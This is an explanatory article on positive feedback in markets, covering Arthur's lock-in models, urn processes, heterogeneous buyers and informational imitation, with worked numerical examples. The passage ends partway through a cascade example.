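# When Positive Feedback Dominates Markets: Imitation, Compatibility and High Adoption Costs

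## What positive feedback in a market is

Positive feedback in a market means that a product's lead in adoption makes its next sale more likely. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1990), in *Positive Feedbacks in the Economy*, explained it by comparing two contests. In the first, electric utilities choose between dams and coal-fired plants. As they build more dams, they use up the good sites and must turn to costlier ones, so coal looks cheaper for the next plant. As they build more coal plants, they bid up the price of coal or provoke pollution controls, and dams look cheaper again. Each technology's growth makes the other more attractive, so the two end up sharing the market in proportions that someone with good cost data could predict.

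The market for home video recorders, by contrast, had positive feedback. Beta went on sale in 1975 and VHS in 1976 (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992, *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*), and neither machine could play the other's tapes. As more households owned VHS machines, video shops stocked more VHS tapes, which made a VHS machine more attractive to the next household, and VHS took nearly the whole market.

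The table lists terms for describing such contests. Many of its examples come from Arthur's *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | A process in which a product's lead in adoption makes its next sale more likely | More VHS owners, more VHS tapes in the shops, more VHS buyers |
| Negative feedback | A process in which a product's lead makes its next sale less likely, for example by raising its costs | New coal plants push up the price of coal, which favours dams |
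| Increasing returns to adoption | The payoff from choosing a product rises with the number who have already chosen it | Engineers learn from aircraft in service, so later buyers get a better aircraft |
| Diminishing returns | Each further unit of output or adoption costs more or yields less than the one before | A coffee planter who keeps expanding ends up on poorer land |
| Installed base | The stock of people or firms already using a product | The 60 million users of Microsoft's DOS operating system |
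| Network effect | A product is worth more to each user when more people use it or something compatible with it | A telephone reaches more people with every new subscriber |
| Compatibility | The ability of users of different products to exchange data or share complements such as software | Owners of an IBM PC and of a rival maker's clone could run the same programs |
| Adoption cost | What a buyer must spend in money, training and adjustment to start using a product | An airline trains pilots and mechanics for its first Airbus |
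| Switching cost | What a current user loses by moving to a rival product | The same airline must retrain them if it moves to another maker |
| Up-front cost | What a producer must spend before it can sell the first unit | The first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million, each later one $3 |
| Multi-homing | Using two or more competing products at the same time | A household that owns both a VHS and a Beta recorder |
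| Tipping | The move of a market from shared use towards one dominant product | In the 1980s most buyers of personal computers moved to DOS |
| Lock-in | A state in which a dominant product keeps winning new adopters and small changes in price or quality cannot dislodge it | Offices buy QWERTY keyboards because typists know them, and typists learn QWERTY because offices have it |
| Path dependence | The final outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on costs and preferences | Two identical islands end up driving on opposite sides of the road |

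### Bigger firms, more users, growing markets

People often confuse economies of scale, increasing returns to adoption and market growth, which leads to many imprecise claims about "winner takes all" markets.

Economies of scale occur within a single firm when its cost per unit falls as its output rises. A storage tank twice as large in every dimension holds eight times as much but needs only about four times as much wall material. The firm gets that saving as soon as it builds the tank, regardless of what happened before, and customers notice only if the price drops. Arthur doubted that savings from plant size alone could explain much, because large plants have sometimes proved cheaper to run but often have not. In his *Foreword to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, the Nobel laureate economist Kenneth Arrow (1994) similarly distinguished static savings like the tank's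 from learning, which builds up with experience and so depends on a product's past.

Under increasing returns to adoption, a product becomes more useful to its users as more people adopt it. Kevin Kelly, in *Increasing Returns*, compares a dairy with a telephone company, each with ten customers. An eleventh customer raises the dairy's sales by about a tenth but does not improve the milk for the other ten. If every telephone customer calls every other, an eleventh raises the number of calls by about a fifth, because the first ten also have someone new to call. A large network alone does not have this effect. According to an analysis of network goods on FindLaw, electricity customers get no direct benefit when a new household joins the grid, because they do not interact with one another through it. The new household may still lower the power company's unit costs, but that is an economy of scale.

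A whole market can also grow without favouring any one company. If a country starts to drink twice as much milk, every dairy can double its sales and the biggest one gains no advantage. The same can happen even where network effects are strong. When rival telephone companies connect their lines, a new subscriber to any of them makes every telephone more useful, and the largest company gains no advantage over the others. Positive feedback, as defined above, requires a gain that goes to the leading product and not to its rivals.

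### Marshall's puzzle

Economists knew about such gains long before the video recorder. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall described an able man who, with some luck, gets a footing in a trade. His credit grows faster than his capital, he attracts good subordinates, and he can afford specialised machines, so each success makes the next one easier. Marshall argued that if several firms compete and each one's costs fall as it grows, the trade will eventually go to whichever "first gets a good start".

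Suppose five firms have identical costs that fall as they grow. Any of them, once large enough, can undercut the other four, so the market has five possible end states. An economist who knew the facts about costs and demand perfectly could list all five but could not predict which would occur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, compared the situation to a pencil balanced on its point, which will certainly fall, though an onlooker can't predict the direction from its shape.

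With diminishing returns, each firm's costs rise as it expands, so a firm that expands too far loses sales to its rivals. Under the usual assumptions, the market then has only one equilibrium. Much of economic theory depended on this. The English economist John Hicks warned in 1939 that admitting increasing returns would mean "the wreckage of the greater part of economic theory".

### Arthur's answer

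Arthur studied how a market builds up one buyer at a time, instead of looking for the winner in the list of possible end states. When a lead brings a further lead, small chance events, such as some buyers coming early or a firm getting an unexpected order, can determine which end state the market reaches. In another run of the same market, they could lead to a different one.

In the 1983 paper, "chance" refers to small events that are outside the observer's knowledge and too fine for the model to resolve. Someone with infinitely detailed information could in principle predict the winner. The randomness reflects the economist's ignorance, and the argument doesn't require the world itself to be random.

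A little mathematics makes the idea exact. Let *x* be a product's share of all sales up to now, and let *p(x)* be the chance that the next buyer chooses it. After *n* sales, one more sale changes the share on average by

(*p(x)* − *x*) / (*n* + 1).

The share therefore tends to rise when *p(x)* is larger than *x* and to fall when it is smaller. The figures in the following examples are invented, and each example assumes two products that start level. If dams make up 70% of a country's plants and the next plant has only a 40% chance of being a dam, the share of dams will tend to shrink, which is negative feedback. If VHS has 60% of sales and the next buyer has a 75% chance of choosing it, its share will tend to grow, which is positive feedback.

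Now suppose VHS has 60% of the market and the next buyer's chance of choosing it is 55%. Its lead helps, because without one the chance would be 50%, but its share still drifts back towards half. So positive feedback can be present in a market without dominating it. It dominates only when a product slightly ahead wins a larger share of new buyers than its existing market share.

Early events have large effects because of the *n* + 1 in the formula. The tenth sale can change a share by as much as a tenth, while the ten-thousandth can change it by at most one ten-thousandth.

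Probability theorists already had one special case, the Pólya process, in which *p(x)* equals *x*. In his preface to *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) recalls needing a version in which the chance could depend on the share in any way. He worked out the theorems with the Soviet mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, and they published them in 1983. Under suitable conditions, the share settles at a point where *p(x)* equals *x*. If several such points are stable, chance determines which one the share reaches.

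This does not predict the winner in Marshall's case. In Arthur's words, "the fundamental indeterminacy would become a probabilistic indeterminacy". Economists can still test the idea. If Arthur is right, similar markets that develop separately should sometimes end up with different winners, and an early push should have a larger effect than a late one of the same size.

### Four properties, on an island

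The 1983 paper opens with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference. At first, some drive on the left and some on the right. But the more people drive on one side, the greater the advantage of joining them, and once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone ends up driving on it. Arthur drew four properties from the example.

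The outcome may be inefficient. Driving on the left might have suited the island's junctions better, but a driver who sees most cars on the right is sensible to keep right. Sensible individual choices therefore don't guarantee a good result for the island as a whole, though this doesn't mean a bad result is likely.

A locked-in market is also inflexible. Once everyone else drives on the right, a small payment will persuade few drivers to move to the left. Arthur concluded that a government that favours one technology should act at the outset, because a subsidy that could decide an even contest has no effect after lock-in. In the version he finally published, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he added that rational guesses about what later adopters will do can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

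No one can predict the result from the drivers' preferences and the layout of the roads alone, even with complete knowledge of both. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road on the first morning, might matter more.

The last property is dependence on history, which Arthur called non-ergodicity. In a market with diminishing returns, small events average out, so different sequences of them lead to the same market shares. On the island, small events can determine which side wins. A later historian may wrongly attribute the win to that side's merits.

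The island is an extreme case because its drivers don't prefer either side of the road, can't use both at once, and may die if they choose a different side from other drivers. Buyers of most products have preferences, some use several competing products (multi-homing), and choosing an unpopular one usually causes no more than inconvenience. Arthur then modeled two types of buyer who prefer different technologies, and he ended the paper by admitting that whether these properties hold in any part of the actual economy "remains to be empirically proven".

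### From notebook to journal

Arthur knew positive feedback from his training as an electrical engineer. By his own account, he worked out the economic version over a few weeks in the autumn of 1979, while reading about enzyme reactions and thermodynamics at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. He finished the working paper in 1983 and spent six years trying to publish it. The *American Economic Review* rejected it, then the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, then the *American Economic Review* again under new editors. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, after Arthur's second appeal. He rewrote it 14 times, according to IIASA. The paper has since gathered more than 13,000 citations, according to Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

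In *The Legend of Arthur*, Paul Krugman (1998) called the story of Arthur as a lone pioneer "pure fiction". He counted about 140 papers on increasing returns in mainstream journals by 1987, and thought Arthur's models were basically similar to ones Thomas Schelling had developed in the 1970s. Krugman is clearly right that the general idea was neither new nor taboo. His *An Increasing Returns Chronology* lists influential work from 1975 onwards. But much of that work concerned competition among firms with falling costs and its consequences for international trade. In his foreword, Arrow credits Arthur more narrowly with treating increasing returns as a historical process that includes chance events. That claim holds up fairly well against Krugman's criticism, though Arthur may owe more to Schelling than Arthur's admirers acknowledge.

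### What might produce it

Four conditions are the main candidates for making a lead feed on itself.

Buyers may imitate one another. In Arthur's example, which IIASA retells, a person who cannot decide between a Volkswagen and a Fiat asks a couple of car owners. The more Volkswagens there are on the road, the more likely those owners are to drive one and recommend it, even though being common does not make the car better.

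Products may also need to be compatible to be of much use. If people can exchange files only with others who have the same program, a newcomer has good reason to buy what everyone else has.

The other two conditions concern costs, and "high adoption costs" can refer loosely to either. One is the buyer's adoption cost, such as the months an airline spends training crews for a new aircraft. The other is the producer's up-front cost, such as the $50 million spent to produce the first disk of Windows. Up-front costs favour the leader because it spreads the same expense over more sales, so it can charge less or earn more even if its customers don't influence one another. A buyer's adoption cost doesn't automatically favour the leader. If every product on the market takes a month to learn, the learning time gives a new buyer no reason to prefer the leader. It starts to matter when a new buyer can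 save some of that time by choosing the popular product, perhaps because the staff already know it, or when a buyer returns for a second purchase and doesn't want to learn everything again.

Arthur wrote in 1996 that mechanisms of increasing and diminishing returns exist side by side in all industries. The outcome in a market therefore depends on how strong any of the four conditions is, and not just whether it is present, relative to opposing forces such as rising costs or buyers who like different things.

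## When feedback outweighs differences among buyers

Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine, the ring and the mule, side by side until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule could handle a wider range. Mills had access to different cotton, so they preferred different machines. Arthur mentioned the case in 1983 as an example of a shared market. Markets can also stay shared even when products improve with adoption. A lead then makes the leading product more attractive, but perhaps not enough to win over people who prefer its rival.

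### Two types of buyer

If all buyers are alike, increasing returns to adoption lead straight to monopoly. Suppose product A is worth 10 plus 1 for every earlier adopter, and product B is worth 8 plus 3 for every earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A. The second compares 11 with 8 and also chooses A, as does everyone afterwards. Chance plays no part. (If the first two had chosen B, the third would have got 14 from it, against 12 from A after two adoptions.)

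Arthur also considered a market with two types of buyer, in equal numbers. R-buyers naturally prefer A, and S-buyers naturally prefer B. An R-buyer's payoff from a product is *a* + *r·n*, where *a* is what the product would be worth to that buyer if nobody else had it, *n* is the number of people who have adopted it, and *r* is the value each of them adds. An S-buyer's payoff is *a* + *s·n*. For an R-buyer, *a* is higher for A than for B by *u*, and for an S-buyer it is higher for B by *v*.

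Buyers enter the market one at a time, when their old equipment wears out. An observer knows all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers will arrive, so the next buyer is equally likely to be of either type. Arthur's small historical events enter the model through this unknown order.

If B has *d* more adopters than A, an R-buyer who chooses B gains *r·d* from its larger following and gives up the natural preference *u*. R-buyers therefore switch to B once its lead exceeds *u/r*. Likewise, S-buyers switch to A once A's lead exceeds *v/s*.

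Until one of these leads occurs, R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B, and the lead moves up or down by one as if by coin toss. Once one occurs, both types choose the leader. Its lead then grows with every sale, so later buyers have no reason to choose the other. Mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier, because a random process that reaches it never leaves.

For example, let *r* and *s* both equal 1, let R-buyers prefer A by 9.5, and let S-buyers prefer B by 4.5. A locks in when it is 5 ahead, and B locks in when it is 10 ahead. A's position is like that of a gambler who bets 1 on each toss of a fair coin and stops after winning 5 or losing 10. The game is fair, so the average gain must be zero. If *P* is A's chance of winning the market, then

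5*P* − 10(1 − *P*) = 0,

which gives *P* = 10/15, or two thirds. A is the likelier winner because R-buyers are harder to win over than S-buyers. The average length of such a game is the product of the two distances, so lock-in takes 50 adoptions on average. It can come much sooner. In about 3% of runs, the first five buyers are all of type R and the contest is over.

Stronger feedback reduces both of the leads that trigger lock-in, so lock-in happens sooner. In the table, the natural preferences stay at 9.5 and 4.5, and only the value that each earlier adopter adds changes.

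| Value added by each adopter (*r* = *s*) | Lead at which A locks in | Lead at which B locks in | Average adoptions before lock-in | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 96 | 4,416 | 68% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

When each adopter adds 10, the first buyer decides the market. When each adds 0.1, the contest lasts nearly a hundred times as long as it does at 1, and a real market may run out of buyers before it ends. With 1,000 buyers, the two products would still share the market at the end in about 85% of runs. Arthur assumed an endless supply of buyers and acknowledged that lock-in is no longer certain with a finite number. The leads would also be larger if each product gained something from its rival's users, as partly compatible products do.

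The result changes a good deal if the two types are not equally common. If 60% of buyers are S-buyers, who prefer B, and *r* and *s* are both 1, A still wins about 13% of the time, through a lucky run of early R-buyers. If feedback is half as strong, A's chance drops below 2%, because the contest lasts longer and the majority's preference has more time to outweigh luck. Weak feedback can therefore still lead to monopoly, but an observer could have predicted the winner from buyers' tastes.

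With diminishing returns, *r* and *s* are negative. If both equal −1 in the example, even R-buyers choose B once A is 10 ahead, and even S-buyers choose A once B is 5 ahead. These limits are reflecting barriers, which turn the lead back whenever it reaches them. After 10,000 sales, A's share must lie between 49.97% and 50.05%, whatever order the buyers came in. With constant returns there are no barriers. A typical lead after 10,000 sales is about 100, which puts the leader's share only half a percentage point above 50%.

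### Tastes that vary by degree

Most markets have more than two types of buyers, with some people who strongly prefer one product, some who strongly prefer the other, and many in between. Arthur expected this variety to change the mechanism little. He thought the hard barriers would disappear and buyers would switch gradually as a lead grew. But gradual switching affects the outcome, because some buyers may never switch.

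A smooth version of the model shows how. Let *x* be A's share of all sales so far, as in the previous section. Suppose A's following is worth *b·x* to a buyer and B's is worth *b*(1 − *x*), so that *b* is the difference between a product that everyone has and one that nobody has. Buyers' natural preferences are centred on zero and follow a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, with spread *σ*. Half of all buyers have a preference worth less than about 1.1*σ* in either direction. The chance that the next buyer chooses A is then

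*p(x)* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(2*x* − 1)/*σ*)).

At equal shares, the chance that the next buyer chooses A is one half. If A's share rises one percentage point above half, that chance rises by *b*/(2*σ*) points. Feedback dominates only if this rise is more than one point, since otherwise A's share of new buyers is no larger than its existing share. The market therefore tips only if *b* exceeds 2*σ*.

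| *b/σ* | Chance that the next buyer chooses a product with 60% of sales | Share at which the leader settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 60.8% | 75% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 93% |
| 4 | 69.0% | 98% |
| 6 | 76.9% | 99.7% |

Every row has positive feedback, but in the first two it is too weak to stop the shares from returning to half. Increasing the value from 2 to 2.2 is enough for one product to end up with three times the sales of the other. At 3, *p(x)* still equals *x* at an even split, but that point is unstable because any small lead tends to grow. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1991) gives conditions under which a share has no chance of settling at an unstable point. This model meets them, so one product ends up with 93% of sales, and which one it is depends on chance.

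The remaining 7% of sales go to people who like the less popular product enough to buy it anyway. Their number depends on how many buyers have very strong preferences, and the logistic curve assumes that a few do. If preferences were instead spread evenly up to some maximum, and *b* were larger than that maximum, everyone would buy the leading product. The threshold for tipping, by contrast, depends mostly on how many buyers are nearly indifferent, because they are the first to respond to a small lead.

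The same model gives a measure of lock-in. Suppose A has settled at 93% and B then improves by the same amount for every buyer. At *b/σ* = 3, B must improve by about 0.4*σ* before A's dominance collapses. When the feedback is twice as strong, at *b/σ* = 6, B must improve by about 2.6*σ*, more than six times as much.

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, found a similar threshold for people who choose between two options and want to conform to what others do. People choose at the same time, each acting on an expectation of the average choice, and in equilibrium that expectation is correct. Once the desire to conform passes a threshold, there is more than one such equilibrium. If the options are equally good, this threshold is the same as *b* > 2*σ* in different notation. The condition therefore doesn't depend on buyers arriving in sequence, although the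 sequence can explain why a market reaches one equilibrium rather than another.

Dalle (1997), in *Heterogeneity vs. externalities in technological competition*, modelled adopters who respond to their neighbours as well as to their own needs. He too found that the market shifted abruptly from technologies coexisting to one becoming standard as the influence of neighbours grew relative to the differences among adopters.

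### Urns and feedback in proportion to size

Mathematicians usually study these processes with an urn of coloured balls. The urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each ball stands for a customer, and each new customer copies one earlier customer picked at random. This is the Pólya process mentioned earlier, where *p(x)* equals *x*.

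*A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses George Pólya's theorem about this urn to study dominance. The share of black balls always settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one at a time, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In a fifth of runs, one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls, and in a tenth, the final split is between 45:55 and 55:45. Neither colour's share drifts towards dominance or back towards half, so the effect of the first few draws tends to last.

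The number of balls in the urn matters as well as the shares. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, about 63% of runs end with a share between 40% and 60%, compared with 20% when it starts with one of each. If the urn starts with ten of each but each draw adds ten balls instead of one, every final share is equally likely, just as when it starts with one of each and adds one, because each draw adds the same proportion of the starting total. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) concludes that two markets with identical shares can have very different prospects if one is new and the other established.

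Now let a product's pull on new customers be its number of customers raised to a power *k*. A product with 60 customers, facing a rival with 40, has these chances of winning the next one:

- 55% if *k* = 0.5
- 60% if *k* = 1
- 69% if *k* = 2

*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* credits Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher with working out the long-run outcomes. If *k* is less than 1, the shares even out. If it equals 1, the process is Pólya's and the shares are random. If it is greater than 1, one product gets all but a negligible fraction of customers. According to *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023), when the shares even out, the final split does not depend on where the market started or what happened early on.

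An imaginary clock for each product, which rings whenever that product wins a customer, shows why *k* = 1 is the dividing line. The average wait for the next ring is 1 divided by the product's current pull, however long it has been since the last ring. The order of rings then has exactly the same probabilities as the order of draws from the urn. If *k* = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so each product would win infinitely many customers in a finite time. Once one product does so, the other never gains another customer. If *k* = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total grows without limit, so neither product can shut out the other in this way.

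*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives a general theorem on monopoly and permanent leadership. Complete monopoly is certain if the waits add up to a finite total, and otherwise has zero probability. One product is certain to take a permanent lead eventually if the squares of the waits add up to a finite total, which is an easier condition to meet. With *k* = 0.75, for example, one product eventually takes a lead that it never loses, even though both shares approach 50%.

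When *k* is greater than 1, a lead becomes hard to reverse long before one product has a monopoly. Oliveira (2018) proved in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that a product with more than half of an already large market will very probably never fall far below its current share.

These urn models include no natural preference for one color over another, so only weak feedback can limit a leader's advantage. This may be why their predictions look too extreme when *k* is greater than 1. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) acknowledges that real monopolies are usually weaker than those in the model, and that markets often have more than one very large player. Varied tastes would produce weaker monopolies, as they did in the smooth model.

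### Returns with and without a ceiling

In Arthur's two-type model with an endless supply of buyers, monopoly is certain because payoffs rise without limit. A large enough lead for A outweighs S-buyers' preference for B, however strong. But unbounded increasing returns are in general neither necessary nor sufficient for monopoly, as Bassanini and Dosi (1998) showed with a simple counterexample in *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*. They argued that economists who took Arthur's model to show that unbounded returns are both necessary and sufficient had misread it.

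In the main example of Arthur's 1983 paper, the lead needed to make buyers switch to the leading technology stays the same as the market grows. He noted in a footnote that if this lead grows fast enough with the market, buyers may never switch.

Suppose each product's payoff rises with the logarithm of its number of users. The payoff has no ceiling, but each doubling of users adds only about 0.69. Suppose also that each type of buyer has a natural preference worth the logarithm of 4, or just under 1.39. S-buyers then switch to A only when it has four times as many users as B. That requires a lead of 60 in a market of 100 users, and 600,000 in a market of a million. If each buyer's type is as random as a coin toss, a million buyers will rarely produce a lead of more than about 2,300. If neither product gets far enough ahead very early, neither ever will, and they split the market evenly.

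Whether one product takes over the market depends heavily on how many users each product starts with. This happens in about 28% of runs when each begins with one user, but in only about six runs in a billion when each begins with ten. In both cases, returns to adoption increase without limit.

A ceiling, on the other hand, doesn't rule out monopoly. In the earlier example, with natural preferences of 9.5 and 4.5 and each adopter adding 1, if adopters after the twentieth add nothing, A takes the whole market in about 40% of runs and B in about 7%. In the rest, slightly more than half, both products get close to the ceiling before either is far enough ahead. The leader then can't become any more attractive, so R-buyers keep choosing A and S-buyers keep choosing B.

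Arthur had conceded this in 1983, writing that if the gains from experience run out and payoffs level off, the situation gradually comes to resemble constant returns, and both technologies can share the market. Such gains often do run out. The outcome then depends on how their ceiling compares with the strength of buyers' preferences. If a following can add at most 4, an S-buyer who prefers B by 4.5 will never leave B.

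Bassanini and Dosi (1999), in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Role of Convergence*, similarly argue that the eventual outcome depends on how strong increasing returns are relative to the differences among adopters. Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, extend this to forms of organisation, which can also coexist if the people choosing them differ enough.

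### How long it takes

All these results concern the very long run, and markets often change before reaching it. In the smooth model, how fast shares settle depends on how close *b/σ* is to the threshold of 2. At *b/σ* = 1, total sales must grow about fourfold to halve a product's lead over an even split. At 1.9, they must grow more than 100,000-fold. A product with a 60% share in such a market would look locked in, although its share was drifting back towards half too slowly to notice.

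Dominance can develop much faster. If every new buyer chooses the leader, its rival's share of total sales halves each time those sales double. Bassanini and Dosi proved a general version of this difference in speed. They argued that it explains why markets with network effects seldom show stable sharing without an overwhelming leader: a market heading for such sharing would take so long to settle that a new technology would arrive first. Kattuman and Lewis thought that stable sharing between one dominant firm and several smaller ones was more common than outright monopoly. Both observations can be true if the typical outcome resembles the 93% outcome in the smooth model, with a clear leader and a surviving rival.

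Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2017), in *Dynamic Increasing Returns and Innovation Diffusion*, tried to match an urn model to a few decades of data on the replacement of steamships by motor ships in five European countries. The motor ships' share of the fleet took 8 years to go from 25% to 50% in Finland and 18 years in Norway. In the model, each new adopter asks three earlier ones and follows the majority. When they ran it for a limited time, the average path of the winning technology was S-shaped, like the real data.

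An S-shaped adoption curve is weak evidence for positive feedback, because it has other possible causes. According to a 1925 magazine article, a motor ship burned 15 tons of fuel a day, compared with 30 for an oil-burning steamer, and could carry 20% more cargo. Shipowners who replaced worn-out steamers at different times, purely to save money, could have produced much the same curve.

### Prices, waiting and foresight

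Arthur kept the model simple by leaving out three things that real buyers and sellers do. Nobody owns the technologies, so nobody sets their prices strategically. Buyers cannot delay their choice. A buyer's payoff depends only on earlier adoptions, so buyers don't need to guess what later buyers will choose.

Strategic pricing could change the outcome most. In the main example, an S-buyer prefers A by only 0.5 when A is 5 ahead. If B had an owner, a discount of slightly more than 0.5 would keep that customer. When A is 50 ahead, the discount would have to exceed 45.5. Sellers therefore have good reason to spend heavily at the start, and the market may go to the product whose owner has more money instead of the one with luckier early sales. Once A is 50 ahead, its owner could charge S-buyers up to 45.5 more than B costs without losing them.

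If the owner charges more than that, S-buyers return to B and the lead stops growing. Dosi and colleagues studied firms that cut their prices until they reach a target share and then raise them. Under this policy, a growing share attracts buyers at first but deters them later. Price competition can therefore intensify the early race but leave room for a rival later.

The effect of waiting is harder to predict. In the model, people buy when their old machine breaks down. If they could put off the purchase, those with strong preferences would probably buy first, while people who were nearly indifferent waited to see which product won. The outcome would then stay undecided for longer, but a few enthusiasts would have more influence over it. If everybody waited, neither product would gain enough users to become attractive.

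Whether foresight matters depends on where the increasing returns come from. Some technologies, such as aircraft, improve through experience as more people adopt them, but later sales do not improve the design a buyer gets today. Leaving out foresight does little harm in that case. It is a serious omission when users need to share a standard, because the technology's value to a buyer then depends partly on who adopts it later. Suppose A is 3 ahead. Its chance of winning is already 13/15, or 87%, and an S-buyer who can work this out may choose A at once instead of waiting for its lead to reach 5, which brings lock-in closer. Arthur suspected in 1983 that expectations could be self-fulfilling even if they had very little basis.

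The model also assumes that neither product ever changes, apart from the gains from adoption. In *Innovation and Lock-in*, Cantner and Vannuccini (2016) questioned whether lock-in is inescapable when firms keep innovating. In their model, better-than-average products gain market share, which pushes the market towards monopoly, but each product can also improve in its own right. Under some conditions, a market heading towards monopoly turns back. Something similar can happen in Arthur's model if a product improves enough. In the main example, when A is 50 ahead, a new version of B worth 46 more to everyone would win back the S-buyers, though not the R-buyers.

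## Imitation of earlier buyers

Arthur kept his 1983 model simple by assuming that R-buyers and S-buyers know exactly what each product will be worth to them. Real buyers are often unsure, and they can easily learn from other people's choices. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a restaurant because people are waiting outside it. This is sensible if those people know more about the local food than the visitor does.

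### Four reasons to follow a crowd

The visitor might treat the queue as evidence that the food is good. She might also have noticed the busy restaurant only because of its queue, and never seen the quiet one round the corner. Popular products are also easier to find online. Bestseller lists, search results and trending videos favour what people have already chosen, as *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* points out. The visitor might also conform because she would feel awkward going against everybody else. Or she may enjoy a full room, in which case the other diners have improved what she is buying.

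The last of these is a network effect, not imitation. Suppose a trusted friend has told her exactly how good the food is in both restaurants. She no longer needs the queue as evidence, and she already knows where both places are, but the full room is still livelier. If she instead orders a delivery that nobody will see, neither the liveliness nor the awkwardness matters, but she could still learn something about the food from a queue.

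In practice, people imitate earlier buyers for a mix of reasons. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, note that people use a song's popularity as a sign of quality, but also benefit from hearing the same songs as their friends, which gives them something to talk about. Researchers can't separate these two reasons using sales figures alone.

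### Asking people who already own one

A popular product has more owners who can describe it, so buyers can learn more about it. Buyers who dislike risk tend to prefer the product they know more about, even if they don't expect it to perform better. Arthur called the resulting advantage informational increasing returns. *Information contagion* (Arthur and Lane, 1993) models this effect. Each buyer asks a random sample of earlier buyers which of two products they chose and how well it worked. The buyer then revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and weighs expected performance against risk.

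*Learning by the experience of others* (Narduzzo and Warglien, 1995) illustrates the model with a motorcyclist who wants a program to help with repairs. Of the earlier buyers, 80% chose one program and 20% the other, so if he asks ten of them, about eight will describe the popular program and two the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that owners' scores for either program have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of eight scores will typically miss the true average by about 3.5 points, and the average of two by about 7. If both programs average 60 in his sample, the popular one is therefore the safer purchase. Once he buys it, he becomes one more person who can report on it.

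Popularity can matter even to a buyer who doesn't mind risk. Suppose he expected both programs to score 40 and gives that expectation as much weight as one owner's report. Eight reports averaging 60 raise his estimate for the popular program to about 58, but two reports with the same average raise his estimate for its rival only to about 53. The popular program looks better because he has heard more good news about it. If he had expected both to score 80, the same reports would lower his estimates to about 62 for the popular program and 67 for its rival, and he would choose the rival. This mechanism can therefore produce negative feedback when buyers' expectations are too high.

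In this model, one program usually dominates the market without taking all of it. When one program has 80% of the market, about 3% of buyers who ask ten owners will still find that at least half of them own the other program. The dominant product need not be the better one. Lane and Vescovini (1995) showed that buyers who use Bayes' rule and choose the best option for themselves can leave an inferior product with a substantial share of the market, while a simple rule of thumb always gives the whole market to the better product. The likely reason is that cautious buyers avoid a product with few reports, so nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better.

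Narduzzo and Warglien tested the model on economics and management students in Venice. The students came one at a time, and each saw the choices and scores of six earlier participants. Both products' scores came from the same range, so neither was better. In four of the first six contests, one product built up a clear and stable lead, with as much as 80% of choices. In two contests with 40 other students each, participants could try the products themselves up to six times, and both contests ended with a split of 55% to 45%.

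In longer contests, with 175 to 254 participants, the leader ended with a share of between 56% and 75%. The 56% share is weak evidence of imitation, since 176 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten. Chance would almost never produce a 75% share. The experiment therefore supports imitation as a mechanism but suggests that its strength varies a lot between runs.

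Interviews suggest this was because few of the students reasoned as the model assumes. Some chose the product with the highest single score, which unintentionally favoured the popular one, because five reports are more likely than one to include a very high score. Others avoided the product with the lowest single score, which favoured the less popular one, because five reports are also more likely to include a very low score. Some simply followed the majority.

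### Copying choices without seeing results

Buyers often know what other people bought but not how it turned out. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that even rational buyers can then copy a mistake. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar theory the same year, in which people choose from a continuous range of options and only one is right.

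Suppose a product costs 1/2 and is worth either 1 or nothing, with equal probability, and its worth is the same for everyone. Each buyer has a private hint, such as an impression from a demonstration, that is right two times in three. Buyers decide one after another, seeing all the earlier decisions but none of the earlier hints. A buyer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Say the product is in fact good. The first buyer follows her hint, so she buys with probability 2/3. The second buyer can work out what her hint was. If his own agrees with it, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

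- Both buy, with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Neither buys, with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- One buys and the other doesn't, with probability 2/9.

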